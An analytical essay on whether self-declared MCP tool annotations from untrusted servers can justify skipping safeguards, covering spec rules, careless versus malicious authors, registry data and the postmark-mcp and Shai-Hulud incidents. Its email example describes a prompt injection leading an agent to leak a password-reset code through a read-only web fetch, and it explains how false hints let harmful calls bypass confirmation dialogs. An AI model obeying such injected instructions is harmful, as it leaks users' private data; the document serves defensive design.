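# Whether self-declared tool metadata from untrusted servers can carry safety weight

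## What a tool server says about itself and who acts on it

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other software as well as write text. The model itself only produces requests, such as a request to delete a note, and an ordinary application around it carries them out by calling functions, known as tools. Many tools come from outside parties. For example, a company with a calendar, database or bug tracker publishes a program that offers its functions to any agent, and users connect their agents to such programs even though they were written by strangers.

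The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools. Since March 2025, it has let developers attach a few labels to their tools, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. The application can use these labels to decide when to ask its user for permission, but the developer who wrote them may be careless or hostile. Reviewers of the first proposal asked in 2025 whether a label from such a source should ever change how the application protects its user, and the same question has come up with every later proposal for new labels.

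### From the author's code to the host's decision

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines the host as the AI application, for example Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools and data to hosts. The host creates a component called a client to maintain its connection to each server. Because the client is part of the host, a rule for clients is in effect a rule for hosts. Some servers run on the user's machine. Others, like the one that the error-monitoring company Sentry operates on its own platform, run remotely and typically serve many clients at once. A host that uses a remote server receives only the server's replies, not its code.

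Take a small notes server with two tools. `search_notes` accepts a phrase and returns the notes that contain it, while `delete_note` accepts a note's identifier and removes that note for good. The author writes two functions and, beside each one, a definition: a name, a description, a schema for the arguments and (optionally) some annotations, which is the protocol's word for the labels. When the host sends a `tools/list` request, the server returns the definitions. Without the caching fields, the core of the reply looks like this:

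```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "search_notes",
      "description": "Find notes that contain a phrase",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "phrase": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["phrase"]
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
    },
    {
      "name": "delete_note",
      "description": "Delete one note permanently",
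      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "id": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["id"]
      },
      "annotations": {
        "destructiveHint": true,
        "idempotentHint": true,
        "openWorldHint": false
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The author typed `readOnlyHint: true` by hand, and no step in the protocol compares it with what the function does. If a later version of `search_notes` started deleting old notes, this reply would stay the same until somebody edited it.

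The host then merges the tools of all its servers into one registry and shows it to the model. Suppose the user asks the agent to find the notes on a trip to Lisbon and delete the duplicates. The model requests `search_notes`, then `delete_note` with an identifier from the search results. The host receives each request before the server does, and can either send the `tools/call` request at once or first show the user a dialog with the tool's name and arguments. The server then runs the function and returns a result, which is the only record the protocol gives the host of what the function did.

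The definitions can also change while the server is in use. The server can notify the host that its list of tools has changed, and it sets how long, in milliseconds, the host may keep a copy of each list. A hint therefore reflects how the author described the tool when the host last fetched the list.

### Four hints and their defaults

The Model Context Protocol schema defines a display title and four true-or-false fields, all optional. The last column below gives the example behaviours from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

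| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
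| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities | true | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

Most of the values are easy to choose for the notes server. `delete_note` is destructive, but it is also idempotent because deleting the same note again changes nothing. A tool that added notes would have `destructiveHint: false`, but it would not be idempotent because each repeated call would add another copy.

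`openWorldHint` is harder to set. In the schema, web search has an open world and a memory tool has a closed one. A private store of notes resembles the memory tool, but if users paste web pages into their notes, `search_notes` will return strangers' text to the model. According to the blog post, "external" can mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs.

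"Read-only" is also stricter than it may sound. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, explains that read-only tools do not create, update or delete data in any system. On that reading, a `search_notes` that stores each query in a history table is not read-only. An accurately labelled read-only tool can still contribute to harm. For example, `search_notes` can copy a password from a note into the model's context, and another tool in the same session could then send it elsewhere. The blog post uses the example of a tool that searches email, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has, and a label on one tool cannot describe that.

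The default annotation values describe the worst case. If a server provides `delete_note` without annotations, a host that follows the schema treats it as a tool that modifies data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties. The host treats an unannotated `search_notes` the same way, which is inaccurate but at most gives the user an unnecessary dialog. With the opposite defaults, an author could get a deletion past the host without a dialog by leaving the annotations out. The designers made annotations optional to keep the barrier to entry low, according to the Model Context Protocol post, and many servers ship without any.

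The caution is also easier to lose than the table suggests, because when a server omits a hint, the host has to supply the default. In Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the generated Python types, every hint starts out as `None`, and the default appears only in the comment beside it. If a programmer writes the natural line `if destructive_hint:`, Python treats `None` as false and the host skips the warning. The blog post reports that clients vary in how strictly they follow the pessimistic defaults, though it doesn't give a cause.

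In the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A tool that changes nothing cannot be destructive. The host therefore has to check `readOnlyHint` first and, if it is true, ignore the other two. Otherwise, it would conclude that `search_notes` is both read-only and destructive, because the definition above omits `destructiveHint`, which defaults to true. `openWorldHint` has no such condition, since a web search modifies nothing but still brings in outside text.

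If a server marks `delete_note` with both `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true`, the second value is meaningless under the schema, so the most permissive field cancels the warning. A careful host could treat the contradiction as a reason to ask the user, but the schema does not require it to.

### The rule about untrusted servers

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification includes the rule that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The capitals matter because, under the conventions in the specification's overview, words like "must" and "should" have their formal, binding sense only when they appear in capitals.

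The comment in the Model Context Protocol schema goes further than the rule on the tools page: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." The rule on the tools page concerns how far a host believes a hint, and it leaves some room for what the host does next. A host might doubt everything an unknown author writes and still add a warning when that author labels a tool destructive. Taken literally, the schema comment forbids this as well, because deciding to warn is a decision about tool use. But the comment is less binding than the rule by the specification's own convention, because its "should" is in lower case.

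The overview also lists a principle, with "must" again in lower case, that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. If that means a new dialog for every call, not even a hint from a trusted server could remove one, yet the blog post gives skipping the dialog as an example of what `readOnlyHint` is for. The two are consistent if a user can consent in advance to a group of calls, but the overview does not say so explicitly. It does acknowledge that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level, so a host can silently approve every tool labeled read-only and still exchange valid messages with its servers.

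The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, keeps the rule. It removes the opening handshake and protocol-level sessions, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists the differences from the November 2025 revision, has no entry on tool annotations, and the earlier schema has the same four hints, defaults and sentence about tool-use decisions.

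The tools page and the overview both refer to trusted servers without defining the term or offering a test, so whoever builds or configures the host has to decide which servers to trust. A server can include its own name and version in its replies, but the protocol does not verify them, so an unknown notes server could return the name of a famous one. The schema therefore advises clients, in capitals this time, against using these details to change behaviour or relying on them for security decisions.

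### Safety weight

A hint has safety weight in a given host if changing only the hint's value changes a safeguard that the host applies. Everything else must stay fixed, including the tool's code, the call's arguments, the user's settings, the state of the session and whatever the host knows about the server from other sources. Safeguards include confirmation dialogs, warnings, blocks, sandboxes (restricted environments that limit the damage a program can do) and checks on a tool's output. Hosts can also use hints in other ways, most of which have little to do with protecting the user.

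In symbols, let S(h, x) be the set of safeguards that the host applies to a call when the hint has the value h, which may be true, false or missing, and everything else about the situation is x. The hint has safety weight if

S(h, x) ≠ S(h′, x)

for at least one situation x and one pair of values h and h′. To find out whether the hints of one particular server have safety weight, restrict x to situations that involve that server. A host can then give weight to hints from its owner's internal servers and none to hints from a stranger's.

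A host that shows a dialog before every call gives no safety weight to `readOnlyHint`, as long as its other safeguards also ignore the field. If it skips the dialog for `search_notes` because of the hint, the hint has safety weight. A hint that affects the host's decision in at least one case has safety weight, even if the host consults it only occasionally. For example, a host might block open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. In most sessions a different `openWorldHint` would change nothing, but in some it determines whether the host blocks the call.

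Display is the clearest case where metadata is useful without carrying safety weight. If an unknown author supplies a misleading `title`, the worst outcome is a bad display name, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post of March 2026. Search and filtering are similar. A host could let its user list only the tools whose authors call them read-only, and every call would still go through the same checks. The post found no client that let users filter tools by their annotations. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled.

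Retries are a borderline case. When a connection drops in the middle of a call, the host cannot tell whether `delete_note` ran, and `idempotentHint: true` suggests that it can safely send the same call again. If the hint is wrong, the retry can do damage, such as paying an invoice twice. Still, in a host that never asks the user about retries, the hint affects how often an approved call is sent and leaves the safeguards unchanged. The hint does carry safety weight if it makes the host skip a confirmation it would otherwise have requested before retrying.

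The definition also leaves out a hint's influence on the user, which a designer should worry about. If a host always asks for approval but prints "read-only, according to the server" in the dialog, the hint has no safety weight under the definition, because the dialog appears regardless of the hint. The words could still easily influence which button the user presses. The blog post reports finding no client that showed annotations in approval prompts.

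A hint carries safety weight if the host's policy relies on it, whether or not the hint is true. A host that skips the confirmation dialog for `search_notes` because the tool is marked `readOnlyHint: true` will skip it even if the tool erases the notes.

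## The argument that a server's own hints are worthless

Reviewers raised this problem before the hints became part of the protocol. Basil Hosmer, of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the proposal that introduced them, according to *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026). *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), the March post on the protocol's blog, quotes two comments from the review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable." Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even `title`, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

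Including `title` is justified, even though it is only a display name, because hosts that follow the schema of Model Context Protocol (2025) display a tool's title, if it has one, instead of its name. A deletion tool could therefore appear in a confirmation dialog as "Search notes". Ignoring the title wouldn't fully solve this, since the tool's author also chooses the name.

According to the Model Context Protocol post, the designers compromised by calling everything a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints by default. Clients can otherwise decide how far to rely on a hint, based on what they have learned about the server. The copy of the March 2025 specification hosted by Glama (2025) puts the warning about annotations directly under the statement that tools represent arbitrary code execution. A client that calls a tool is letting somebody else's program run, and the tool's description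 comes from the same people as the program.

The compromise applies Spahr-Summers's question to the server instead of the hint, but doesn't quite answer it. A client has no basis for giving weight to hints from a server it knows nothing about, and even when it knows a lot about the server, it still has to work out what the hints add. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, still lists the relation between annotations, trust and security as an open question.

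### The argument in five steps

Written out, the reasoning behind Hosmer's rule is:

1. The server's author chooses its hints freely.
2. Nothing in the protocol checks a hint against what the tool does.
3. An author who wants a harmful call to pass will declare the tool safe.
4. The host cannot tell that author from any other.
5. Therefore, the hint should not change any safeguard that the host applies.

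Premises 1 and 2 are facts about the protocol, as the notes server showed. The developer gyorgy adds in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that there is no signature or outside verification between the author and the client.

Clients do check some of the other things that tool authors write. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires a client that connects over HTTP to drop a tool whose author has broken the rules for copying arguments into request headers. It also recommends that clients check a tool's structured results against the format its author declared. Clients can make both checks because they have the tool's definition and its results. But they can't tell from a list of search results whether `search_notes` deleted anything from the server's database, because the list could look honest either way.

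Premise 3, about motive, is plausible because the protocol doesn't penalize a false hint and the author can gain a lot from one. For example, Dumbris reports that the Copilot assistant in Visual Studio Code shows a confirmation dialog for every tool except those marked `readOnlyHint: true`. An author who wants a hidden deletion tool to avoid that dialog has an obvious reason to send `true`.

The argument for premise 4 is that a careful author and a lying one can send identical messages, however many labels are added. Sam Morrow of GitHub has proposed that a host could send a tool's arguments to the server before the call and receive hints for that call alone. This would help an honest author whose `manage_notes` tool both reads and deletes, because the author currently has to label the tool destructive even for calls that only read. But gyorgy points out that a server can send false hints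 in this reply as easily as in the original list. A malicious author might even prefer the new method, since the server could return accurate hints for harmless calls and false ones only for harmful calls.

### What follows for malicious authors

The argument works against any hint that switches off a safeguard meant to stop malicious server authors. A malicious author who knows or guesses the host's policy will pick the value that leaves the weakest safeguards in place, so the policy protects against this author only as well as its most permissive branch does. If `readOnlyHint: true` removes the confirmation dialog, the host protects its user from this author no better than a host with no dialog.

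Suppose that a user's agent has 1,000 tools and that five of them secretly delete files, all five marked read-only. A host that asks before every call gives the user a chance to refuse each of the five. A host that skips the dialog for read-only tools gives the user no such chance, however accurate the other 995 labels are. (The user might approve the five calls anyway, since the dialog shows only what the host has been told, but that is a weakness of dialogs in general.)

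The assumption about the safeguard's purpose matters because confirmation dialogs also catch the model's mistakes. In an example from the Model Context Protocol post, a user asks an agent to clean up old files, and the host lists what the agent is about to delete. Here the server may be honest, and the danger is that the model has picked the wrong files. Premises 1 to 4 do not show that a host should ignore hints when deciding where to put such a dialog.

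The conclusion is broader than the premises in another way, because it covers every hint, including warnings, while premise 3 covers only authors who declare a harmful tool safe. Each main reply to the argument either denies a premise or relies on one of these gaps.

| Reply | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Many wrong hints come from careless authors, and many authors are honest | The step to the conclusion, because premise 3 describes only malicious authors |
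| A false claim can cost its author something outside the protocol | Premise 1, that the choice of hint is free |
| A host can act on cautionary hints and ignore waiving ones | The step to the conclusion, because premise 3 concerns only claims of safety |
| The host has other grounds for trusting some servers | Premise 4, that the host cannot tell authors apart |
| The host or a third party writes the label | Premise 1, because the author no longer chooses it |
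| A signature identifies who made the claim | Premise 4, but only as far as identity goes |
| Somebody compares the hint with the code or with observed behaviour | Premise 2, that nothing checks the hint |
| Confinement prevents what the author said the tool would not do | Premise 3, because a false claim no longer gets the harmful call through |

Some of these replies weaken the argument even though the premise they attack remains true. For example, Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* proposes that a curated registry verify hints against a server's source code. Premise 2 would still be true, because the protocol would still check nothing. But it would no longer support the conclusion, because the host would have a reason to believe the hint that did not depend on the server author's word.

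### Useless or redundant

A broader objection is that no server's hints have any safety value. A host should ignore hints from a server it distrusts, and hints from a server it trusts are redundant because it has already decided that the server is safe. gyorgy comes close to this argument by observing that the usual uses of annotations assume the host has already decided the server is honest.

The claim that an untrusted server's hints are worthless is right for `readOnlyHint: true`. The Model Context Protocol post agrees that this hint isn't actionable from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation only makes sense if the host trusts the hint. The post does suggest that a policy engine, which applies fixed rules to each call, could use imperfect hints by cross-referencing them with other signals. This helps only if at least one of those signals comes from a different source, and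 even then the hint may add little. The tool's name and description don't qualify, because the same author writes them and, if malicious, can easily make them agree with the hint.

The claim about trusted servers is weaker, because trusting a server's descriptions is different from considering all of its tools harmless. A company can trust its own notes server completely and still want a dialog before `delete_note`. The objection does have some force where trust is greatest, when the same organisation runs both the host and the server. It can then put its own labels in `_meta`, a field for custom metadata, and doesn't need a standard hint. The blog post recommends this for labels that matter only in such deployments. An off-the-shelf host won't read custom keys it doesn't recognise, so a standard hint is needed when it connects to a server built by somebody else, which is also the case in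 which trust is hardest to establish.

Many hosts avoid the dilemma by not separating the two groups. The Model Context Protocol post reports that most clients treat every installed server as trusted. A stranger's notes server that a user installs to try out then gets the same trust as one that their employer runs behind a login. If the host also skips dialogs for read-only tools, the stranger's hints carry safety weight, although nobody has checked whether they deserve it.

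Describing the hints as a matter of user experience can obscure their effect on safety. Dumbris advises client developers to use annotations for "UX decisions", such as running read-only tools without confirmation. gyorgy also counts skipped prompts as a user-interface benefit, though only for trusted servers. Skipping a prompt makes the interface more pleasant, but it also removes a safeguard. Colour-coding the tools or sorting them by their hints would improve the interface without removing that safeguard.

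### Whether a hint needs to be true

By March 2026 the community had five open proposals for new annotations or closely related capabilities, and the Model Context Protocol post offered tentative questions for judging them. One is whether an annotation needs trust to be useful. The post places `title` and `readOnlyHint` at opposite ends of this spectrum. According to the post, anyone who proposes an annotation should say where it falls, because that determines which clients can use it.

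The post also distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If an annotation's value depends on it being true, the proposer is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. For the notes server, a contract might be a database credential that can read notes but not delete them. If `search_notes` tried to delete a note with this credential, the deletion would fail, whatever its author had declared.

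Another question in the post is what a client would do differently because of the annotation. If there is no concrete answer, the annotation probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Together, these questions leave fairly little room for hints, since a good one has to change what the client does and still be useful when some servers get it wrong.

`destructiveHint: true` works as a hint, since a false alarm only gives the user one unnecessary warning. `readOnlyHint: true` works much less well when a host uses it to skip the dialog, because that decision makes sense only if the tool really is read-only. By the maintainers' own test, this use seems to need a contract, even though the same post lists skipping the dialog as the example behaviour for the hint.

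The post's allowance for some errors can justify the existing hint only when the errors have little to do with how harmful a tool is. If a trusted server mislabels one tool in a hundred, and the mislabelled tools are mostly minor, the user may reasonably prefer an occasional unapproved write to constant dialogs. Malicious authors, however, put false labels on precisely the calls that do damage, so a low overall error rate gives little reassurance.

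### When every hint is true

Even if every hint were accurate, a host still couldn't infer from `readOnlyHint: true` that a call was safe. The blog post's `search_emails` tool shows why.

An agent might have two tools, `search_emails` and `fetch_page`, the second of which retrieves a web page. The user asks for a summary of today's email, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to find a password-reset code and open a web address with the code in it. Language models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell them apart from the user's, so the model may comply. The attacker's web server then receives the code as part of the address. An honest author could have marked both tools as read-only, since neither changed anything in the user's mailbox or files. A host that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools would have run both without asking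 the user.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the underlying pattern the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. For each tool t in a session, let P(t), U(t) and E(t) mean that the tool provides the first, second or third of these capabilities. The session is exposed to this kind of theft if

(P(t) for some t) and (U(t) for some t) and (E(t) for some t).

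In the example, `search_emails` provides P and U, and `fetch_page` provides E. Without `fetch_page`, data has no route out, even though `search_emails` and its label are unchanged. The risk therefore depends on the whole session, and a label on `search_emails` alone cannot determine it.

The Model Context Protocol post describes a real demonstration of the attack, in which researchers combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that executes code on the user's machine. According to the post, the code-execution tool is the critical link, since an agent with unrestricted command-line access can send data anywhere, whether the tool came through MCP or was built into the host. MCP contributes by making such combinations easy to assemble, because users routinely connect several servers in one session.

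The current hints don't give a host enough information to evaluate the condition above. Dumbris notes that none of them marks access to sensitive data, and that `openWorldHint` combines reading untrusted input with sending data out. Both `search_emails` and `fetch_page` could truthfully carry `openWorldHint: true`, for different reasons. `destructiveHint` doesn't help either, because sending an email only adds something, even though a leaked password can't be taken back.

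Several proposals would fill these gaps with separate labels for sensitive data and for tools that can send data out. A host could then treat a session as tainted once it had read untrusted content, and block or ask about any later call that might leak something. This is sensible if the labels are accurate, but they would still come from the servers. Since the condition requires all three capabilities, one false label can be enough to hide the danger. If a malicious author labels the only tool that can send data out as unable to do so, the host will treat the session as safe, even if every other label is correct.

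## Careless authors and malicious authors

Many wrong hints are careless mistakes. The notes server's author might copy the annotations from `search_notes` to a new tool without reading them, or rewrite a function and forget to update its label. The argument for ignoring hints assumes instead that the author wants to get a harmful call past the host.

The two threat models are a careless author and a malicious one. The careless author means no harm, but their hints are missing, copied, outdated or wrong. The malicious author chooses hints to get harmful calls past the host's safeguards. Both can send the same false `readOnlyHint: true`, but the error arises differently. If a host announced that it would stop asking users before calling idempotent tools, the careless author's mistakes would not change, because they came from haste or confusion, while the malicious author would respond by setting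 `idempotentHint: true` on the tool that steals data.

A malicious author picks the hint value that most weakens the host's safeguards, while a careless author's mistakes don't depend on those safeguards. A host can therefore measure how often careless authors get a hint wrong, adopt a policy that relies on the hint, and expect the error rate to stay roughly the same. The same approach fails for malicious authors, because they have no reason to lie in a hint until some host starts to rely on it.

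The distinction is not perfectly clean, because honest authors also respond to how hosts behave. One who is tired of complaints about confirmation dialogs might label a borderline tool read-only. But that author, unlike a malicious one, has no reason to understate the risk of the most harmful calls in particular.

### A worked example with 1,000 tools

In a hypothetical catalogue of 1,000 tools, 600 only read data and 400 write it. Ten of the writing tools are malicious, and all ten are labelled read-only. The other 390 have honest authors, but 10% of these tools are also labelled read-only by mistake.

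| Kind of tool | Total | Declared read-only | Not declared read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Writes, honest author | 390 | 39 | 351 |
| Writes, malicious author | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All tools | 1,000 | 649 | 351 |

A tool that the host picks at random has a 40% chance of being one that writes. Of the 649 tools declared read-only, 49 write, so the hint lowers that chance to 7.6%. This makes the hint very useful for predicting whether a tool writes.

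But the share of malicious tools moves in the other direction, from 1.0% to 1.5%. By Bayes' rule,

P(malicious | read-only) = P(malicious) × P(read-only | malicious) / P(read-only) = 0.01 × 1 / 0.649 ≈ 0.015

Every malicious author in the example declares their tools read-only, so the middle term is 1 and the hint can never reduce the malicious share. The 351 tools in the last column are the ones correctly labelled as not read-only. A host that asks its user only about those tools would never ask about a malicious one.

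Whether the hint is good news overall depends on what the errors cost. Let an unprompted ordinary write cost 1, an unprompted malicious call cost M and a read cost nothing. The expected loss from one unprompted call, with each tool equally likely, is

- before the host sees the hint: (390 + 10M) / 1,000 = 0.39 + 0.01M
- after it sees "read-only": (39 + 10M) / 649 ≈ 0.060 + 0.0154M

The expected loss is the same with or without a "read-only" label at M = 61, where a malicious call does 61 times the damage of an unwanted note. The label lowers the expected loss if M is smaller and raises it if M is larger. Stealing a password-reset code could easily put M above 61.

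The break-even point is M = 61 because a "read-only" label rules out the 351 honest writing tools with correct labels, each of which would cause a loss of 1. Removing them lowers the average loss only if it was below 1 to begin with, and that average, 0.39 + 0.01M, reaches 1 at M = 61. The careless error rate doesn't affect this, so the break-even point would still be 61 if careless authors mislabelled none of their 390 tools, or half of them. With one malicious tool instead of ten, and 399 honest writing tools, it would be 601.

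Harm below the break-even point doesn't by itself justify skipping a dialog. At M = 20, the expected loss after a tool is declared read-only is about 0.37. If a dialog always caught the bad call, skipping it would make sense only when showing it would burden the user more than about a third as much as an unwanted write.

### What registry data show about carelessness

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) has the largest count of hints, though it is mainly about how agents recover from failed or repeated calls. The researchers took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested the tool list from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. The researchers didn't call any of them, so the data cover only what authors declared, not what the tools do.

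The author set `destructiveHint` on 52.8% of the tools even though `readOnlyHint` was true, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Much of this comes from a single publisher, which fills in all four hints on every tool and whose 1,274 servers supply 45.0% of all the tools. Without that publisher, the figure is 26.0%.

This is weak evidence of carelessness, because some authors have a good reason to fill in a field that does not apply. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a reviewer's request to set the annotations explicitly to true or false for every tool. An author who complies will add a meaningless but harmless `destructiveHint: false` to each read-only tool.

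Repetition within a server is more suggestive. Trofimov and Novikov treated each tool's four values (each true, false or missing) as one pattern. On the median server that sends any hints, the most common pattern covers 79.4% of the tools. Copying values from one tool to the next would produce this repetition, but so would having mostly search functions on a server. Some authors clearly distinguish between their tools, since 76.7% of the servers with several tools and at least one hint use more than one pattern. Trofimov and Novikov decline to infer the server authors' intent from the values, which seems right.

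Many authors write no hints at all, which is the clearest sign of carelessness. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar launched each server once, without credentials or repairs, and 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% carried no hints. Authors seem to make the choice once per server, since 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had hints on none, and no server had hints on only some of its tools.

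Every one of those tools had a valid input schema, which the protocol requires. So these authors get the required part of a definition right but often skip the optional part. Afsar had previously tested a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, where only 41.5% of tools lacked hints, so well-known servers make hints look more common than they are. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on an even smaller share of tools in its own sample, 325 of 1,856.

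Under the pessimistic defaults, a missing hint errs toward caution. The dangerous mistake is a false hint that waives a precaution. Neither Trofimov and Novikov nor Afsar could count those, because they didn't compare hints with tools' behaviour. Some authors certainly make this mistake or one close to it, since OpenAI warns developers who submit plugins that incorrect or missing labels are a common cause of rejection.

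Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, provide a rough check on the invented 10%. They classified a sample of tools from the servers' source code. An estimated 5.4% of the destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own and carried either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: false`. That estimate covers only tools that an automatic search had flagged as possibly destructive, and adding the ones it missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. The example's 10% concerns a different mistake, ordinary writing tools that claim to be read-only, but it is at least of a plausible size. (*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* studies the related problem of descriptions that do not match the code.)

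### Honest authors who read "destructive" differently

Some of these errors may not be errors to the people who wrote the labels. The protocol's schema contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a tool that overwrites a note is destructive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead defines a destructive tool as one that performs irreversible actions. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, offers developers a template for an update tool with `destructiveHint: false`. Applied to three ordinary actions, the two definitions disagree on two of them:

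| Action | "Not purely additive" | "Irreversible" |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a note and keep no old version | Destructive | Destructive |
| Move a note to a bin from which the user can restore it | Destructive | Not destructive |
| Send an email | Not destructive | Destructive |

An author who uses the Nuxt template to overwrite notes would be wrong under both definitions. They might have decided that an update isn't destruction, or they might just have copied the template.

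Yao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty even with a written guide. They had two language models from different companies classify each tool independently. The models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, with a kappa of 0.70 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed on what kind of confirmation the server required in 95% of cases, with a kappa of 0.93. The models could evidently read the code, so at least part of the difficulty seems to be that the word "destructive" is ambiguous.

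Two people then labelled 60 of the tools. They felt sure whether 56 of them were destructive, and disagreed with the models on five of those. In all five, the models had chosen "destructive", but the people considered the action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. The researchers estimate that removing such cases would cut the number of destructive tools by about 12%. The same problem affects `readOnlyHint`. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a forum member advises a developer to label a tool that generates a checkout link as read-only because it creates no data. That advice's correctness depends on whether the shop stores a record for each link, which neither the word "read-only" nor the tool's name indicates.

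Authors who mislabel a tool in good faith belong with the careless ones for choosing safeguards, because their errors don't depend on what the host does. But asking them to take more care won't help, since they already believe the label is right. Their errors are also correlated. If a hundred authors copy the same wrong label from a template, a host will see it a hundred times, and that agreement is not evidence that the label is correct.

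### The postmark-mcp package

At least one malicious server is well documented. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was stealing email. The package let AI agents send messages through Postmark, an email service. From version 1.0.16, one added line sent a blind copy of every message to the developer's address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same version. Postmark said that it had no involvement with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm before the incident.

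The postmark-mcp package was clean for only about two days, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). The developer published version 1.0.0 on 15 September and version 1.0.18, which contained the backdoor, on 17 September. Koi's account stresses the trust the package had built up by working flawlessly for 15 versions. It also says a package can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but that doesn't fit this case. The short gap looks more like a plan from the start than an honest developer's change of heart, although the dates alone can't prove it.

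Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 in total. These figures can both be right, because the package had disappeared from npm by 25 September, but downloads did not stay at 1,500 a week for long. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use.

Snyk also published the code of version 1.0.18, in which the developer registered each tool with a name, an input schema and a function, but no annotations and therefore no hints. So this malicious author stole email without giving any false hints. Correct hints wouldn't have exposed the theft either, because `sendEmail` changes something and contacts outside parties with or without the backdoor, so its hints would have been the same in both versions.

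A host that followed the pessimistic defaults would have asked the user before each email. The dialog would have shown the recipient, subject and text, because the model supplies those as arguments. It would not have shown the blind-copy address, which the developer had hard-coded in the function, so a user who read the dialog carefully would still have approved the call. The server also continued to report its version as 1.0.0, so a host that checked only that field would have missed the update.

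The case therefore confirms that people publish malicious MCP servers, but it is no evidence that they lie in hints. Attackers would often gain little by lying at present, since 32 of the 41 open-source hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default, so the lack of known false hints from attackers offers little reassurance.

### When an attacker takes over an honest server

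A server can also pass from an honest author to a malicious one without changing its name. On the evening of 23 November 2025, a worm (a self-spreading program) published infected versions of 17 packages belonging to Postman, an API software company unrelated to Postmark. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of Postman's MCP server among the infected versions.

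Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, traces the attack to packages from another project, AsyncAPI, which an attacker had compromised earlier that day. Some of Postman's services use AsyncAPI. One of Postman's automated builds had no lockfile, a file that fixes the exact version of each dependency, so it installed the infected packages. The build also had access to an npm publishing token, which the worm used to publish three infected versions of each Postman package within about fifteen minutes.

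Postman removed 13 of the packages after roughly five hours. It couldn't remove the other four itself, because other public packages depended on them, and npm's staff took those down almost eleven hours after publication. (Chehab's summary gives a total of about six hours, which doesn't match the timeline in the same post.)

Postman was honest throughout, but an attacker controlled three versions of its server, so neither threat model fits every version. The models have to apply to a particular version of a server and whoever controlled its code, rather than to the package name. Such an attacker doesn't need to write a false hint, because the honest author's labels are already in place. A hint that was accurate for version 2.4.9 becomes false if the attacker adds a hidden write to the same tool in 2.4.10.

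OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) reports that this worm stole tokens. In Postman's own build, it could act once the infected packages were installed. A similar infection on a user's machine might do its damage before the host has fetched any tool definitions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes both compromised dependencies and servers that change their behaviour after an initial audit.

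### Safeguards for each kind of author

A host can guard against many careless authors' mistakes with simple measures. The pessimistic defaults turn a missing hint into an extra dialog. Reviewers who check labels before publication, as OpenAI's do, can point out a mistake to an author who would like to fix it. A shared definition with examples would clarify words like "destructive". The host can also skip some dialogs when it has good reason to believe the authors are honest and the possible damage is small.

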